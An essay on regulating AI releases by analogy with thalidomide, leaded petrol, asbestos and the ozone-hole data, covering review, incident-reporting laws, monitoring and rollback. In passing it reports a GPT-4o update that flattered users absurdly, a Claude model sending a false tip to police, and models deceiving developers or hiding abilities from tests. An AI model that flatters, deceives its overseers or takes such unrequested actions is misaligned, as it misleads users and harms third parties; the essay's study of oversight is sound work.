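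The White House settled, at least for now, on a voluntary review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described the plan in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finalised the framework but not published it. A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its 120-day clock, reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), should run out around February 2027.

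That month Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). The history of thalidomide is a strong argument for his proposal, because Kelsey had the authority to wait and nothing to gain from the sale. AI companies have a great deal to gain from each release, and the people who would suffer most from a biological attack or a large cyberattack still have no say in it under a secret, voluntary framework.

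The best case against requiring approval before release starts with how AI models differ from drugs. A reviewer can ask whether a sedative is safe for adults with insomnia, but a model has countless uses, and nobody could prove it safe in all of them. Out of Control points out that many models last only 10 to 15 months, so a slow review could consume much of a model's useful life. Large companies can afford lawyers and delays more easily than start-ups and universities can. Officials also get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something good, so they tend to be too cautious. Out of Control also argues that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

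Kelsey's example also gives Hinton's side less support than it seems to, because her evidence of harm came from Europe, where the drug had been on sale for three years when she began her review. A regulator who reviewed an AI model before anyone used it would have no such evidence, and waiting longer would not produce any. The closest substitute is a staged release, in which a limited group uses the model under supervision and reports what happens. The supervision is essential, because Merrell's distribution of samples was also a staged release but was not adequately supervised.

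The drug figures overstate the harm of delaying most AI models. A patient who waits for the first effective heart drug may die, but someone who waits a month for a new chatbot can use the old one. Delay does much more harm when the new model would find security flaws before attackers do. In that case, a regulator could give defenders early access, which Out of Control also favours.

Much of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. If approval requires proof that a model is safe for every purpose, Out of Control is right that requiring approval would do more harm than good. A narrower rule would require a model to pass published tests for a few severe harms, set the regulator a deadline, and ban release until the regulator decides. Thirty days might be reasonable, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable in less time than a 180-day review would take. Judging by the drug reviews,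 this rule would do more good than harm for the few most capable models, but it would be hard to justify for a start-up's modest one.

The White House plans to exempt cheaper open models, which fits that reasoning as long as cheap models are also weak. But price is a poor guide to danger, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A regulator should base the exemption on what a model can do in tests.

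### Writing the decision down before the results

Evaluators can't give themselves Kelsey's legal powers, but they can copy some of her method. Before testing starts, the evaluator and the developer should agree in writing on which results would delay the release and what happens if a test is unfinished. The agreement can allow the developer to release anyway, but a developer that has to publish that term may decide to allow another week for testing.

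The report should then give one of three verdicts for each harm: found, unlikely or undetermined. An evaluator should call a harm unlikely only if the test would probably have detected it, and should say how probable that is. The positive controls described earlier provide an estimate. If a tester's methods recover a hidden ability in 8 models out of 10, a clean result deserves some confidence, but if they recover it in only 2, the verdict is undetermined. Kelsey's letters to Merrell similarly listed what was missing, so the company could not mistake an unanswered question for a favourable answer.

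The developer should name the person who makes the final decision and publish that person's reasons for overruling any evaluator who wanted to wait. The staff who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had no way to make OpenAI answer them before the launch.

After each release, evaluators should also record which of their warnings proved justified and which problems they missed. When a developer holds a model back, evaluators can keep testing it to identify and count false alarms too. After 20 or 30 releases, developers that share these records could begin to replace the invented numbers in the table of 1,000 products with real ones.

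## Finding harm after release and withdrawing the product

Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. By the end of 1959, doctors had described both nerve damage and a malformed child, but they took two more years to connect the malformations with the drug.

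### The nerve damage

When the neurologist Voss asked Grünenthal in 1959 about nerve damage from thalidomide, the company denied knowing of any. On 14 April 1960 Heinrich Mückter, one of the researchers behind the 1956 mouse paper, wrote in an internal document that reports of side effects were increasing and that some doctors and pharmacists wanted the drug put on prescription. He insisted that "everything must be done" to prevent this, because over-the-counter sales brought in so much of the company's revenue. Ruthenberg quotes the document and reports that thalidomide made up nearly half of Grünenthal's turnover by the winter of 1960 (*About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, 2016).

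Two weeks after Mückter's memo, Voss described three patients at a congress in Düsseldorf, and other doctors reported more. One of them, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients and refused when Grünenthal tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. The paper still did not appear until May 1961, and *The History of Thalidomide* could not establish why. By the end of that month, at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage were known, and Grünenthal was finally taking steps to put the drug on prescription.

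Requiring a prescription for thalidomide in West Germany a year earlier would probably have reduced the number of malformed children without preventing the disaster. Sweden sold the drug only on prescription from the start, and more than 100 Swedish children had the typical limb defects. Relative to population, that is roughly a seventh of the West German toll, though the two countries differed in other ways.

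### Tracing the malformations

In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist named Weidenbach described a baby with malformed arms and legs. He found no similar case in the German literature, or in records going back to 1913 at a Bavarian institution for disabled children. He did not establish until 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide.

By 1961 the increase in limb malformations was obvious. A doctor named Wiedemann reported that his clinic had seen 13 cases in ten months, nearly 40 times the rate in the 1950s, when it saw four in the whole decade. He ruled out infection, radiation and attempted abortion, and concluded that some new poison was responsible.

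Thalidomide was hard to identify as the cause of the birth defects because so many people bought it without a prescription. Widukind Lenz, the Hamburg paediatrician, asked one family about new medicines, and their list of ten did not include Contergan, thalidomide's German brand name. Parents could easily forget a sleeping tablet, and some had taken thalidomide in a mixture that wasn't labelled as containing it.

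Another paediatrician, Weicker, nearly identified the cause in August 1961. He had details of 20 cases, and five of the families mentioned Contergan. But somebody had told him that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such malformations, so he dropped the idea. His reasoning was sound, but he had been misinformed. Frances Kelsey was still keeping the drug off the American market.

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had an easier job because the malformations he saw were rare. He delivered a baby with malformed arms on 4 May 1961, and similar cases followed at his hospital on 24 May and 8 June. They were the first he had seen there, and the hospital delivered 4,000 babies a year. If the usual rate were one in 28,000 births, or one case every seven years at that hospital, the chance of two more cases within five weeks of the first would be about 1 in 10,000. Thalidomide was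 the only drug in the mothers' case notes, and the hospital stopped using it on 13 June.

McBride then twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals, but the professor didn't think the evidence justified the expense. McBride also told the Australian representatives of Distillers, the British distributor, but the company's head office received his report only on 21 November. Lenz later said nobody had documents showing what happened in the five months between.

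Lenz first suspected thalidomide on 11 November, as he recalled in a 1992 lecture reprinted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*. He telephoned Grünenthal on the 15th or 16th (accounts differ), then sent a registered letter. Weicker rechecked his files, which had grown since August, and found 34 cases in which the mother had taken the drug. Grünenthal argued for about ten days. On Sunday 26 November a national newspaper published Lenz's suspicions, and the next day Contergan, Grünenthal's brand of thalidomide, was off the market.

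The injuries continued after the withdrawal. A woman who took a tablet that weekend, five weeks after her last period, would have given birth in late July 1962. West Germany registered more than 900 new victims that year. Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan kept selling the drug for several months. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that the drug was sold in 46 countries under many different names. The Swedish brands were Neurosedyn and Noxodyn, so Swedish doctors who read about Contergan did not realise that their patients were taking the same drug.

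One AI model can appear in hundreds of products under other companies' names. An incident report should therefore identify the model and its version as well as the product.

### Why rare injuries are easier to trace

In April 1962, some doctors still doubted that thalidomide caused the malformations, partly because many women had taken it and had healthy children. The malformations disappeared after the withdrawal, which settled the question. The evidence was clear because the malformations were a signature harm, like the cancer that DES caused. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) found them in 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not become more common.

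In a hospital the size of McBride's, 0.17% is about seven babies a year, where doctors would normally see none. If the drug had instead caused seven extra cases of common birth defects, which McBride said normally affect 1.5% of babies, the hospital's yearly total would have risen from 60 to 67. Chance alone moves a total of that size up or down by about eight from year to year. A good chance of detecting the increase would have required comparing about 85,000 births from before the drug with 85,000 from after it, and that hospital would have needed 21 years to reach each number.

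Harm from lead in petrol is even harder for a watchful doctor to notice. A child who loses five IQ points looks well, and nobody knows what the child would have scored otherwise. But a study designed to look for the loss can be quite small. With about 140 children in each of two groups, one with high lead exposure and one with low, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, although they would also have to rule out other explanations such as poverty. The Public Health Service could have run a study of that size if its planned follow-up had not lapsed after 1926.

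AI can cause both kinds of harm. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 gave answers so absurdly flattering that users posted them online within days. If a chatbot made its users slightly lonelier or slightly worse at writing, no single user could tell, so no one would report it.

### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

The popular story that NASA's computers discarded the evidence of the ozone hole is only partly true, according to *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Schmidt, 2017). In the story, satellite software rejected very low readings over Antarctica as errors, and NASA found them only after British scientists published their own measurements in May 1985. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, had told this story himself until he looked for a reference.

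The software flagged the ozone readings as unreliable but kept them. It calculated ozone by comparing readings with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of how much ozone lies overhead. It flagged any result far outside that range. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the team noticed the problem within hours of processing the October 1983 readings. Slow computers delayed that processing until June 1984.

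The team ruled out a fault in the satellite and then compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station had wrongly recorded normal ozone, at about twice the satellite's figure, because somebody had read the wrong channels on its instrument. New data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite that October. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but the British paper came out before the conference.

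Although Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, a summary submitted five months before the British paper is strong evidence for their account. But Joseph Farman, who led the British work, complained in an interview quoted below Schmidt's post that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody had passed this on.

The British had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm their low readings. Their letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team. A Japanese scientist also reported low ozone at a conference in 1984, but the report drew little attention. So three groups had good evidence, but the only measurements NASA could easily check its own against were the faulty ones.

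AI developers run filters that flag suspicious conversations. They should track the share of conversations flagged as well as the conversations themselves, because a sudden rise may mean that something in the world has changed rather than that the filter is broken. They also need more than one outside source to check their findings against, such as poison centres, schools or crisis lines.

### Yellow cards and their limits

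Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964. A doctor who suspected that a drug had harmed a patient filled in a yellow card and posted it to the Committee on Safety of Drugs. Patients can now report too. The FDA keeps a similar record, its Adverse Event Reporting System, which anyone can search. American drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, but doctors and patients mostly choose whether to report. (Weidinger and colleagues write that all of them have to, which overstates the duty.)

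Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that voluntary reporting schemes typically missed 94% of side effects. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a risk from them alone. News coverage can also cause a surge in reports about a drug that is no more dangerous than before.

Even a scheme that missed this many cases would have caught thalidomide's nerve damage. If doctors had reported only 6% of the 1,300 cases, officials would have had 78 reports that Grünenthal couldn't deny receiving. The scheme would have been much less useful for detecting the malformations, because a doctor has to suspect a drug before filling in a card, and until 1961 almost nobody did. To detect those, officials would have needed a register of all malformed babies, whatever the suspected cause.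 Brazil, where leprosy patients still took thalidomide long after the disaster, has used this approach. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* describes a search for births that fit the drug's pattern of injuries. But Ibarreta and Swan warn that surveillance limited to gross malformations and cancers would have missed most of the harm DES did.

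Reporting works best when the harm is unusual for the person who has it. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Myocarditis is rare in teenage boys, so reports to the American vaccine database stood out, and officials added a warning and changed the dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. They also describe how reports to an FDA database showed that some medical devices failed more often for patients of certain races, which led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials.

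### What AI developers must report

Reporting rules for AI are new and mainly cover the largest developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has a separate reporting requirement for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
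|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage); injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State emergency services office |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
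| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

New York's shorter deadline is useful in an emergency, but the definition of a reportable incident matters far more. Neither state's law would normally require a report of a death like that of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, because he was one person and nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it. The European duty could, since it covers deaths to which an AI system contributes indirectly. But it applies only if the developer learns of the death and accepts the connection, and Grünenthal refused for years to accept that its drug had caused harm.

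A separate California law, SB 243, addresses this harm more directly. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will show how many users the chatbot identified as in danger, but not how many it missed or what happened to users afterwards.

The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police would probably fall outside all three laws in the table, because it injured nobody. Reports under these laws would also miss harm like that from lead, which was spread thinly over millions of people, because a developer would have no single event to report.

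The public will see little of what developers do report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, and the European reports are confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. But it also prevents anyone outside government from searching the reports for patterns that regulators have missed, as researchers can with the FDA's database. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database is open to everyone, but it relies heavily on news stories, so it omits most incidents that journalists don't cover.

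### What developers can see for themselves

A developer that hosts its own model has a record of nearly every use, which no drug company ever had. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups large numbers of conversations by subject and summarises them without staff having to read each one. OpenAI used the same sort of monitoring to estimate how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. A hospital would have needed years to collect as much data.

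An AI developer's records don't cover what happens after a conversation ends. The developer can see that someone asked about chest pain, but not whether they went to hospital. It has agreed by contract to keep no records for some business customers, and it sees nothing when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Detecting harm from AI partly resembles the thalidomide case. As in 1960, the maker holds most of the evidence and decides what to do with it. No public record shows an AI developer denying reports it had received, as Grünenthal did. If an outside body received copies of serious complaints, it would be harder for a company to start denying them.

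### Rolling back a model and recalling a copy

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o everywhere at once, about four days after releasing it. No drug regulator could withdraw a drug worldwide that quickly. The FDA warned against using the drug DES in pregnancy seven months after Herbst linked it to cancer in 1971. Ibarreta and Swan report that the Dutch authorities followed in 1974 and the French in 1977, and that doctors in Mexico, Uganda and Poland were still prescribing it to pregnant women in the early 1990s. A developer that hosts its own model can avoid these delays if it wants to act. A rollback stops new exposure, but it can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice.

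Withdrawing a model is harder once its weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been released, because anyone who has a copy can run it, change it and pass it on. The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, came out in October 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that a dataset used to train such models contained images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that distributors stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company that had released the model took its copy down from a popular download site in August 2024, but other people's copies stayed in circulation.

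Withdrawing a harmful model after other people have downloaded it poses the same problem as withdrawing asbestos. Even when people agree that the product is harmful, the maker can't get it back because it is already in other people's hands. The model is harder to remove, since a contractor can strip asbestos out of a building and know that it is gone, while a deleted file may have a thousand copies elsewhere. Unlike asbestos, though, an old model becomes less dangerous relative to the alternatives as better models appear.

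### Asbestos in the United States in late 2026

The United States still allows a few uses of asbestos, more than 90 years after a British study showed that it scarred workers' lungs. The EPA issued a ban in 1989, but the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. Congress strengthened the underlying law in 2016. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. Its administrator noted that over 50 countries already had bans, according to PBS's *EPA announces comprehensive ban on asbestos*.

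EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1* gives the timetable for the bans. The ban on asbestos brakes took effect after six months and the ban on most asbestos gaskets after two years, so both now apply. Eight chlorine plants that filter chemicals through asbestos have more time. Most must stop using it within five years, but a company converting three plants to a different technology has up to 12 years to convert the last one. A nuclear site in South Carolina may use asbestos gaskets until the end of 2037.

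In 2025 the EPA considered rewriting its chrysotile asbestos rule, which could have taken two and a half years, but dropped the plan that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). Chemical industry associations had sued because they thought the ban went too far, as had a union, firefighters and public health groups who thought it did too little. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the cases. Engelhardt wrote for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that none of the challengers had shown the personal injury needed to sue.

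The ban therefore stands, but the court did not rule on whether it is lawful. The opinion mentions that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule, so the next challenge may succeed.

According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the challengers lost because the union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one, and the court considered the firefighters' future risk too speculative. The firefighters had cited data showing that they get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate. Gelman writes about compensation for injured workers, so he is not a neutral source, but the problem he describes is real, because nobody can identify the victims of a slow, statistical harm in advance.

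None of this removes the asbestos already in floors, ceilings and pipes. In November 2024, EPA (2024) found that it poses an unreasonable risk when somebody disturbs it, for example by cutting or demolishing, but not when it stays sealed in place. Two years later, the agency has not issued the rule it promised, and Gelman describes this older asbestos as unregulated. That is too strong, because existing workplace and demolition rules cover some of it.

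### When people depend on the product

The chlorine plants got extra time because cities use chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Before the 2024 rule, an association of wastewater agencies warned that an immediate ban would "almost certainly cause shortages" (Arkansas Online, *EPA bans asbestos still used in US*). The association had an interest in cheap chlorine, but it was probably right. If a regulator had acted 50 years earlier, the plants could have switched one at a time as they wore out.

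People also come to depend on AI models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, the company said, about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, which amounts to several hundred thousand people.

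Emotional reliance is a harm that also makes a model difficult to withdraw. The users most attached to a model may have the best reason to stop using it and be the most likely to suffer if it disappears overnight. Doctors have the same problem with some sedatives, and they usually reduce the dose gradually. A developer could give notice, let people save their conversations, and direct those who are struggling to human help. The developer should need less time to remove a fault as plain as GPT-4o's flattery, which few people had had time to get used to.

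Businesses depend on models too, and developers often agree by contract to give them months of notice before retiring one. Those contracts should have an exception for safety. Customers also need a tested replacement, because a company that has built its hospital software around a single model will fight any withdrawal, much as the chlorine industry did.

### Settling the response before release

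The time to choose a threshold is before anybody has a reason to argue with it. These examples are illustrative, and a real developer would set its own numbers:

| Signal | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A death or serious injury in which the model may have played a part | One credible case | Senior staff read the whole record and notify the regulator |
| The same strange harm to people who don't know each other | Three cases in a month | Compare the model with its predecessor and prepare a rollback |
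| Confirmed complaints about a common harm | Ten in a week, if four is normal | Rerun the relevant tests on the live model |
| Share of conversations that filters flag | Twice the recent average | Read a sample, and check the filter as well |
| A slow harm that produces no complaints | A set difference in a yearly study of users | Outside experts advise on restricting the product |

The third threshold would rarely cause a false alarm. If complaints arrive independently at an average of four a week, ten or more will occur by chance in about one week in 120. If a new version triples the true rate to 12, complaints have a 76% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week and a 94% chance of reaching it within two. A developer that wants to react faster can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, which take little work to handle if the first response is only to rerun some tests.

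At all times, including weekends, a named person should have the authority to restore the previous version without asking the sales department. Mückter knew about both the nerve damage and the sales figures, and he was a poor choice to weigh one against the other. The developer must also keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back to it.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should host the model first, perhaps for six months, and publish only if no signs of harm appear. Hosting won't show what people do with the model once they have removed its safeguards, so testers should try removing them during those months. Researchers and small companies that want the weights will have to wait, but the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are published.

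Each confirmed incident should then lead to a test for the next model. For example, Weidinger and colleagues suggest that if monitoring shows that a model's code runs properly but people often misunderstand and misuse it, evaluators can start testing whether people understand the code as well as whether it runs. Each new test should have an owner and a deadline. If the developer decides an incident doesn't need a test, it should record why, so that whoever investigates the next similar incident can check whether the reason was sound.
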